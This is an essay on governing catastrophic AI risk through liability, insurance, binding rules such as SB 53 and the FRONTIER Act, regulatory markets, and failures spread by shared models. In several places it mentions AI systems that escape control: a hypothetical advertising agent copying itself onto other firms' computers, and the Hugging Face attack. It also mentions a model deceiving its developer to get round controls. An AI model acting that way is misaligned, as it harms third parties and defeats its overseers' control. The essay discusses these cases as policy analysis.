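The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge labs for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that if an AI system killed a million people, ordinary damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases, where the lab can pay and the accident shows that it risked something far worse.

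Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to manage its advertising, and the agent copies itself onto other companies' computers and does $10 million of damage before someone stops it. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. But the lab evidently released a model that could escape control, and the lab may have been lucky that the model did so little harm. A court following Weil's approach would make the lab pay for the risk it took as well as the damage.

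In the trillion-dollar example, the lab would not have to pay for 9 billion dollars of the expected harm. If it expected 90 smaller accidents of the same kind, adding 100 million dollars of punitive damages to each would add the missing 9 billion to its expected liability. A precaution costing 5 billion dollars would then be worth buying, provided it prevented the small accidents as well as the large one.

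Punitive damages will encourage a lab to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe if it can do so cheaply. Some disasters may also happen without a smaller accident first, so courts would have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. And a lab that owes an extra $100 million for each revealing accident has a strong reason to conceal it or settle quietly, which would make it harder for other labs to learn from the failure.

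Courts would also have to set damages for the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Experts disagree enormously about how likely such disasters are, and a tenfold change in the estimate would change the damages tenfold. Weil's supporters can answer that courts now treat these damages as zero, which is probably a worse guess.

American law would make the proposal difficult to carry out. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, though legislatures could relax this requirement. The constitutional limits are harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is exactly ten times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for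 harming people outside the case. Weil's damages would go further, since they would reflect harm that nobody has yet suffered.

Liability is poorly suited to providing public goods such as safety research, as an article from the Institute for Law & AI accepts, even though its author thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. Even a lab that pays for all the harm it causes gains only part of the benefit when it publishes a method that makes its rivals safer.

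### How insurers might reduce the risk

Liability usually leads companies to buy insurance, and insurers then have their own reasons to prevent accidents. But a lab that will never have to pay for an accident has little to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), which comments on a state report, argues that insurance without liability is unlikely to make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they do.

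An insurer can charge careless firms more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or make cover depend on particular precautions. American car insurers went further by developing crash tests and lobbying for compulsory airbags. Insurers can also help provide public goods. An insurer that covers a whole street gains when one house becomes more fire-resistant, because the neighbouring houses are safer too. Similarly, an insurer that covered several labs might pay for safety research that no single lab would fund.

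However, insurance creates moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's controls outweigh this effect. Trout's paper collects evidence on when that happens. Insurers make the most effort to prevent losses when they cover a few large firms against severe accidents. They have struggled with harms that appear decades later, such as disease from asbestos, and with crimes by people who adapt to new defences. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, and insurers that specialise in one industry tend to prevent losses better than general insurers.

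The liability rule also affects insurers' behaviour. If responsibility is unclear, an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent accidents. Under negligence, courts often judge a firm by what others in the industry do. A single insurer covering every lab would want the worst labs to meet that standard, but might not want it to rise, because a higher standard could expose all its customers to new claims. Trout therefore favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

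### A mandate or an industry mutual

Trout doesn't expect adequate insurance to appear without government pressure. He thinks a law requiring many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms would achieve very little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, compete for customers and wait until claims came in to work out how much to charge. The largest labs would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so aren't independent of it.

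Trout would require only the leading developers to buy cover, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion, with no exclusion for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. A lab could not meet the requirement with a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. Insurers told Trout that even a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout each year. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which a leading lab could afford.

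Trout expects commercial insurers to refuse to cover liability above about $500 million. The labs could then form a mutual and insure each other. He prefers this because the members would keep any surplus and could lend the mutual their own engineers. If the labs failed to agree on a mutual, the government could make insurers offer the cover through a joint pool, probably at a higher price. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) adds that the McCarran–Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. A mutual might therefore be able to set safety conditions that labs could not agree on directly without antitrust risk. However, the Act does not protect boycotts, and the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a lab.

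Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. His proposal is also limited, as he partly acknowledges, because insurers can lose only so much. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer covering 20 billion dollars would expect to lose 20 million, so it would have no financial reason to insist on a precaution costing 5 billion. It might insist on much cheaper ones, and Trout expects measures against insurable catastrophes to also reduce the risk of larger catastrophes.

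### The experience of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because of what happened with cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for it, expecting insurers to identify the best defences and reward firms for using them. According to the paper, the market grew but did little to improve security.

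One reason was a lack of data, since companies did not have to report most attacks and preferred to hide them. Attackers also changed their methods. Insurers were surprised by a surge in 2019 and 2020 in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Most insurers relied on questionnaires instead of thorough inspections, so a firm could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Insurers then set prices largely by revenue and industry, so a firm that spent more on security often paid the same premium as one that spent less.

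After a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes made it harder to learn what had gone wrong by discouraging investigators from recording it, in case the victims later used the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise reduce their customers' liability without reducing the danger. They think AI safety is even harder to assess than computer security, and that one fault in a widely used model could produce more claims than insurers can pay. They want governments to require reports, tests and audits before harm occurs.

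Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring certain defences, such as a second form of identification at login. AI insurers can also test a model by trying to make it misbehave, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. He argues that even crude prices could help. A premium that rises with the scale of a lab's operations gives the lab a reason to release models more slowly, although it doesn't reward the lab for making each model safer.

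Trout's evidence that cyber insurance is profitable is less persuasive on this point, because an insurer can stay profitable by excluding the worst risks and charging everyone more. The two sides also disagree less than it first appears. Trout agrees that insurers need mandatory transparency and clearer liability to work well, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can manage some AI risks for which there is good data, such as self-driving car crashes.

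### The nuclear precedent

The closest precedent for a compulsory scheme is the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Utilities had largely refused to build nuclear power stations because they could not get affordable insurance. The Act required operators to carry insurance, placed legal responsibility on them and promised government money for losses beyond the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the cover. Congress later required the industry to fund most of what the government had promised.

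The scheme now has two layers. Since 2024, the operator of each large nuclear site has had to carry 500 million dollars of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about 158 million dollars for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With around 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly 16 billion dollars. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

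Each utility has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants, because it would have to help pay for an accident at any of them. This reinforces the peer pressure that made INPO effective. American Nuclear Insurers also inspects plants and charges more for those with poor engineering. Trout cites a 1981 study which found that the insurer's premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Later experience was closer to the insurer's figure. This is evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data, but they already knew that a meltdown was possible. Insurers failed to anticipate the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

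A scheme for AI would have far fewer contributors. To raise 16 billion dollars, six labs would each have to promise about 2.7 billion, which the richest could afford. Copying the cap on liability would make victims more likely to get some money quickly, but it could also give labs much less reason to prevent a disaster. A trillion-dollar lab with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster now faces an expected liability of up to 1 billion dollars. If the law capped its liability at 16 billion, the expected liability would fall to 16 million. Nuclear operators face the same cap, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects their plants, so the country does not rely on liability to keep them safe.

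The scheme has also never paid out anything close to its limit. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

### Insurance cover in 2026

At the start of 2026, ordinary business policies probably covered most of the small harms that AI was known to cause, such as false answers and copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, so insurers and customers could still disagree about the coverage. Catastrophes were largely uninsured, because standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout on each claim.

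Some insurers were withdrawing even from smaller risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that this caution could eventually improve safety, as it did when cyber insurers began to demand better login security. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer were offering dedicated AI policies, mainly to companies that needed to reassure business customers.

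Trout wrote in January that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance because insurers were reluctant to take on their multibillion-dollar lawsuits. If commercial insurers won't cover those lawsuits, which concerned far smaller harms than a pandemic, they are very unlikely to offer adequate cover for catastrophes voluntarily.

### Liability law in the United States and the European Union

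People harmed by AI in the United States mostly have to rely on state negligence and product liability law, and courts are still working out how to apply it to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but did not decide whether the company was liable. No comparable case has tested whether a lab must pay when a criminal uses its model to hurt a stranger.

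California came close to a clearer rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A fine of that size would hardly influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The limit does not apply to what victims can claim in an ordinary lawsuit.

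The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove a claim against an AI company, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. A new Product Liability Directive is still going ahead, covering products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treating software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, property damage or loss of personal data, and courts can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for a victim to prove one. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. If a defective model contributed to a cyberattack on a hospital, an injured patient might have a case under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover its own costs.

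## Mandatory rules for catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Courts make a lab pay only after its model has done harm, which is too late if the harm is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has permanently escaped human control. Even some strong supporters of private bargaining therefore want governments to set binding rules for these risks in advance.

### Harms that no bargain can cover

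In the worst cases nearly everyone alive could die, so a lab that wanted consent would need it from roughly eight billion people. It would also need consent from people not yet born, who would never live if humanity died out and who can't appoint anyone to negotiate for them. Governments represent future people poorly too, because only living people can vote. But a government can pass a law for future people's benefit without first collecting money from them.

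Bargaining also assumes that whoever causes the harm would stop for the right price. In Coase's example, trampled crops are a side effect of raising cattle, whereas a terrorist wants to kill people. Paying one terrorist would also encourage others to make threats. No court could enforce a contract against an AI system that had escaped its developer. No payment makes up for an irreversible loss such as human extinction.

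Seb Krier accepts this limit in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, even though he is unusually hopeful about private bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Rather than deals between labs, he discusses a world where everyone has a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If a child on your street has asthma, her family's agent could quote a delivery truck a fee for driving past, and the truck's agent would pay it or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could join together almost instantly and name a single price for a factory's extra pollution.

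Such agents would greatly reduce the transaction costs that kept fifteen million people from bargaining with a careless lab. Krier also suggests a way to deter residents from holding out for an absurd price. Their agents could combine everyone's minimum into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so anyone who overstated their minimum would risk losing the deal. But he agrees that none of this would stop someone who intends to release a pathogen, and he calls protection from violence the state's first job. He would also have the state prohibit any "recipe for ruin", a discovery that lets one person threaten civilisation. Krier distrusts central planning and works for a frontier lab, so his conclusion carries more weight than it would from a habitual supporter of regulation. He does not say what rules the labs themselves should follow.

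Regulators could use standard methods to put a price on these risks. American regulators routinely value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion at $10 million each, and a very useful model might be worth more than that. However, economists derive such values from choices people make about small risks to themselves, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay, so the values are a poor guide to a risk that everyone dies together.

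Delaying AI also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug it would have discovered. They have no more say in the labs' talks than the victims of a pandemic do. Under a binding rule, officials whom voters can replace would weigh these losses against each other.

### A fixed limit or a price

A government can set a limit, such as a minimum amount of testing, or a price, such as a fee for each week of testing that a lab skips. Liability works much like a price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two when the regulator is unsure what precautions cost. A limit fixes the amount of safety whatever it costs, while a price lets firms provide less safety when it is expensive.

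Weitzman showed that a limit is better when marginal damage rises more steeply than marginal control cost. Marginal damage is the extra harm from taking slightly less care, and marginal control cost is the extra expense of taking slightly more.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A regulator believes that six weeks of testing is ideal, because at that point another week would cost a lab $6 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm. Each further week costs $1 million more than the last and prevents $3 million less harm. The regulator can require six weeks or charge the lab $6 million for every week short of eight. Only the lab knows whether testing will cost $2 million a week more than the regulator expects or $2 million less.

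If testing is expensive, the ideal testing time falls to 5.5 weeks. A lab still tests for six weeks under the fixed rule, but stops after four under the fee. If testing is cheap, the ideal is 6.5 weeks, and the fee leads the lab to test for eight. In each case, society loses $0.5 million under the fixed rule and $4.5 million under the fee, compared with the ideal.

The result reverses if each extra week of testing prevents only a third of a million dollars less harm than the week before. Society then loses $1.5 million under the fixed rule and less than $0.2 million under the fee, because a few weeks more or less make little difference to the harm.

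Catastrophic misuse is probably a case where harm rises steeply. A model that can't quite guide an amateur through making a pathogen may do little harm, while a slightly better one could contribute to millions of deaths. A lab with unexpectedly large profits might pay a moderate fee and release the better model anyway. However, Weitzman assumes the regulator knows how steeply harm rises and estimates costs correctly on average. Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies for AI, so a limit set in the wrong place could permit a disaster or prohibit a useful model without making anyone safer.

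### What a government can require

The mildest rule requires labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Disclosure imposes little burden and gives officials evidence for later rules, but a lab with weak safeguards can comply by describing them honestly.

Mandatory third-party testing lets outsiders check what a lab discloses. Unlike the auditors in the White House Accord, these testers have a legal right of access, but they still need someone with the power to act on what they find.

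Under licensing, a lab needs permission before it trains or sells a model, as a drug company does before it sells a medicine, and the lab has to show that the model is safe enough. If the government instead has a power to block release, labs can go ahead until an official makes the case for stopping them. Doubtful evidence therefore keeps a model off the market under licensing but leaves it on sale under a blocking power. This difference could matter a great deal for AI because test evidence is so often doubtful.

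None of these powers can recall an open model that people have already downloaded, or directly stop a developer abroad.

### Laws in the European Union and three American states

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also generally calls for independent evaluators. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

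California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack). Developers must also publish a report before deploying a frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk (JD Supra). SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, so a lab can write an undemanding framework without breaking the law, as long as it follows that framework.

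New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives labs less time to report incidents. The New York State Senate's text also provides for rule-making, which could let officials update the details without a new law.

| | Models covered | Time to report serious incidents | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
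| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations, for developers earning over $500 million a year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

The largest EU fine for a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. California's largest fine for one violation would equal about ten minutes of that lab's revenue. The American laws therefore depend heavily on labs caring about their reputation.

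Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three state laws because it thought transparency was the right approach while the risks were still unclear. Legislators who tried to write detailed rules in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. He was especially worried by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model. In an essay that month, he compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly.

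Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and promptly report incidents in the four areas. He expects that even stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft.

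The proposal focuses on deployment, so it might not cover models that a lab uses only internally, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack the following month. Its testing and security rules might still reduce the danger from these models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The closest federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three levels of duties. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. A company that has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly independent audit. A company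 with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time.

The auditor would check whether a lab followed its framework, while the verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework was good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). That principle is sensible, but a verifier who is optimistic about the benefits could accept a very large risk.

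The heavier duties apply only to labs that meet both the revenue and spending tests, which leaves a gap. A lab that had spent $20 billion on a dangerous model but had not yet sold anything would need neither an auditor nor a verifier.

The definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, theft of its weights, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. All three count even if nobody is hurt. An episode like the Hugging Face attack, which fell below California's threshold, would probably count as a loss of control.

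A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk from a model would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

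The bill would fine labs up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to withdraw its main product. The bill also makes wilful defiance a crime, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

### Federal bills after the November elections

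The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed it at the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

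Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November she released a new summary under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. If the federal law gave labs a week to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within two days. The outlet's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law was more protective. The answer isn't obvious when one state demands faster reports and another demands better audits.

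The new version would also require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can set the agenda but can't pass most laws alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will expire in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

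Several other bills cover parts of the problem:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a way of shutting down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and ignoring it could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.
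- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists it alongside the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence.
- Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*).

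By 4 December lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to combine or whether federal law should displace state law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An analyst at Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March framework. That might help win the president's signature, but the framework goals AP lists concern children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, not catastrophic risk. Public opinion may add some pressure, since 64 percent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

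### What regulators don't know

A long-standing objection to regulation is that officials know less than the people they regulate. Krier follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that no planner can gather the practical knowledge scattered among millions of people. Amodei also accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, which can make rules both burdensome and ineffective.

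The argument is strong against an official who tries to decide which uses of AI are worthwhile, but weaker against one who regulates dangerous capabilities, because a few labs hold most of the knowledge about those and the law can make them share it. The labs' knowledge is limited, however. Several were late to discover their 2026 test incidents, and a regulator that relied on their reports would have learned of the incidents no sooner.

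Rules also become outdated quickly. On a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection could also apply to a federal statute that Congress rarely revisits. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and labs would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

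The threshold of 10²⁶ operations shows how a rule can go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After two years, a lab could match a model at the threshold with a quarter of the computation, and the law wouldn't cover the new model. Under the bill, officials must take such advances into account but can only raise the threshold, so Congress would have to lower it.

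The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Licensed verifiers could update their methods as models changed, so the tests would be less likely to become outdated, though the thresholds that decide who must take them still could.

### Capture and political misuse

Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. As with industry standards, strict rules can favour established labs over newcomers. Anthropic intends to back its own legislative proposals with substantial funding, so it would be campaigning for rules that also bind its competitors. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by placing the heaviest duties on the richest companies.

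Capture can also make rules too weak. California legislators dropped a requirement in SB 53 for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Legislators sometimes have good reasons to narrow a bill, but dropping the audits took away a public check on the labs' claims.

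Officials can misuse their powers too. An administration could threaten to suspend a model whose developer had criticised the president, or ignore the dangers of a model built by an ally. Amodei wants protections against favouritism, and the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, hearings and court review would help a company that the government treated unfairly. These safeguards would do much less for the public if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act, because under the July bill no other federal official could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

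Political opposition can also stop safety rules from passing. In 2026, a Utah House committee approved without dissent a bill by state legislator Fiefia that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House, though held by Fiefia's own party, then called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

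These objections are good reasons to define the government's powers narrowly and let courts review them. They are weaker reasons to leave catastrophic risks to the labs, which would still bear only a small share of the losses.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Regulation can fail even when officials are honest and everyone complies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one way this could happen. A developer builds a general-purpose model and chooses how capable and how safe to make it. A specialist company then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and can improve it further. Improvements in capability or safety cost money but raise revenue, which the two companies share on terms they agree in advance.

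In Laufer and colleagues' model, the government first sets a minimum safety level for either company or both, with penalties strict enough that nobody breaks it. They find that a weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

In an invented example with no rule, the developer brings the model to a safety level of 4 because it knows that the specialist won't do all the work. The specialist adds 3, for a total of 7. If the government then requires the specialist's product to reach 6, the developer can cut its own contribution to 1, since the specialist will have to add 5 to sell the product at all. The final product meets the legal requirement of 6 but is less safe than before, because the rule has let the developer shift safety work to the specialist.

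A stronger rule on both companies can have the opposite effect. Each can then count on the other to do its part, and in some cases both earn more than they would without regulation. The effect of a rule therefore depends on where it applies and how strict it is, and the model gives no general reason to prefer no rules.

This matters for the argument over preemption. For three years, the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have displaced state laws on how companies build models, while leaving in place those on how people use them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the federal rules for developers were weak or late, the remaining state rules would fall mainly on specialists and other users, which is the arrangement that can backfire. The draft included federal safety rules for the largest models, which would reduce this danger if they were strict enough.

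The model fits some catastrophic risks better than others. It assumes that customers pay for safety and that a specialist can add it later. A hospital may well pay for a more reliable diagnosis, but few customers will pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. And if a lab's internal AI system escapes, it can harm people without first passing through a specialist who could make it safer.

### Regulatory markets

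Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way for government to regulate AI companies without knowing as much as they do. Hadfield is a legal scholar who also worked on the paper by Askell and colleagues, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets an outcome that companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private firms to work out how to achieve it. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these firms and obey its rules.

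The private regulators compete, so one that finds a cheaper or more accurate test can win customers. The government inspects these regulators and can revoke their licences if the companies they oversee miss the target. Officials therefore need to judge results and supervise a few regulators, instead of keeping up with every change in AI. Amodei offers this as an alternative to testing by a government agency.

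Labs might choose the most lenient regulator. Licensing is supposed to prevent this, but it works best when failures are common enough to show which regulators are lenient. A lax regulator that allowed a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year would still have a 95 percent chance of having the same clean record as a strict regulator after five years. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge regulators by near misses and by its own surprise tests.

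How the government pays private regulators also affects how well they inspect companies. Bova and colleagues, whose 2023 model of competing developers came up earlier, compared two kinds of incentive. Under a "bounty", a regulator earns a reward only when it catches unsafe behaviour. But companies learn to behave safely when regulators watch closely, so the regulators catch nobody and earn no bounties. They then stop paying for good inspections, and unsafe behaviour becomes profitable again.

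Suppose a thorough inspection costs a regulator $2 million more than a superficial one, and the bounty is $10 million. Thorough inspections pay for themselves only if more than one in five labs are unsafe in ways a superficial inspection would miss. A regulator that made its labs safe would stop earning bounties and go out of business.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" incentives instead. The government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. A regulator that would lose a $10 million payment for a miss has a reason to inspect carefully even when it expects to find nothing. But the government must be able to discover some misses, or careless regulators will collect the same payments as careful ones.

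The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would face incentives of roughly this kind. They would lose their licences if models they had verified failed to meet the required level of safety, unless they had reported the problem and the lab had not fixed it. They would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and a federal watchdog would report on this every year. But each lab would choose its own verifier, so a verifier known for finding problems could lose customers long before the government caught a more lenient competitor missing one.

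## Failures that spread because many users depend on the same models

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models, whose developers therefore have extra duties. Financial regulators usually use it for failures that spread from one firm to another or hit many firms at once, and the term has that meaning here. Even a model that isn't unusually capable can cause such a failure by making an ordinary mistake, if many banks, hospitals or power companies rely on it.

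### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks use AI models to approve payments, and each has a 1 percent chance on a given day of a serious model error that stops its payments. If one bank's payments stop, its customers can wait or pay another way, but if five or more banks are affected at once, many people across the country can't pay their bills or receive their wages.

If ten banks each fail on 1 percent of days and their errors are independent, the chance that five or more fail on the same day is about 2 in 100 million, or roughly once in 110,000 years. If all ten use one model with one flaw, that chance is 1 percent, or three to four days a year. Each bank fails equally often in both cases, so it can't tell from its own records whether the other banks are failing at the same time.

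Sharing a model may still be the best choice for each bank. Suppose the shared model fails on only 0.5 percent of days, less often than the alternatives. Each failure costs the affected bank $10 million, and a day when models fail at five or more banks costs the public a further $5 billion. Switching from separate models to the shared one cuts the ten banks' combined expected loss from $1 million a day to $500,000, but raises the public's expected loss from about $120 a day to $25 million.

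### How far firms rely on the same suppliers

Real firms fall somewhere between these extremes. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed financial firms about AI in 2026. The three largest suppliers of access to models accounted for 54 percent of the supplier relationships firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The nearest figure in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) was 44 percent. Outside suppliers now provide 53 percent of the AI systems that firms consider most important, up from 35 percent in 2024, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

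These trends are approximate. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the questions and the mix of firms changed between surveys, and that most of the detailed findings come from only 105 full responses.

An institution that counts its suppliers can also miss that they depend on the same model. A bank might buy fraud detection from one company and a chatbot from another without knowing that both rent the same lab's model. Only 24 percent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77 percent for those they built. European Central Bank research found that institutions that share a technology can face the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

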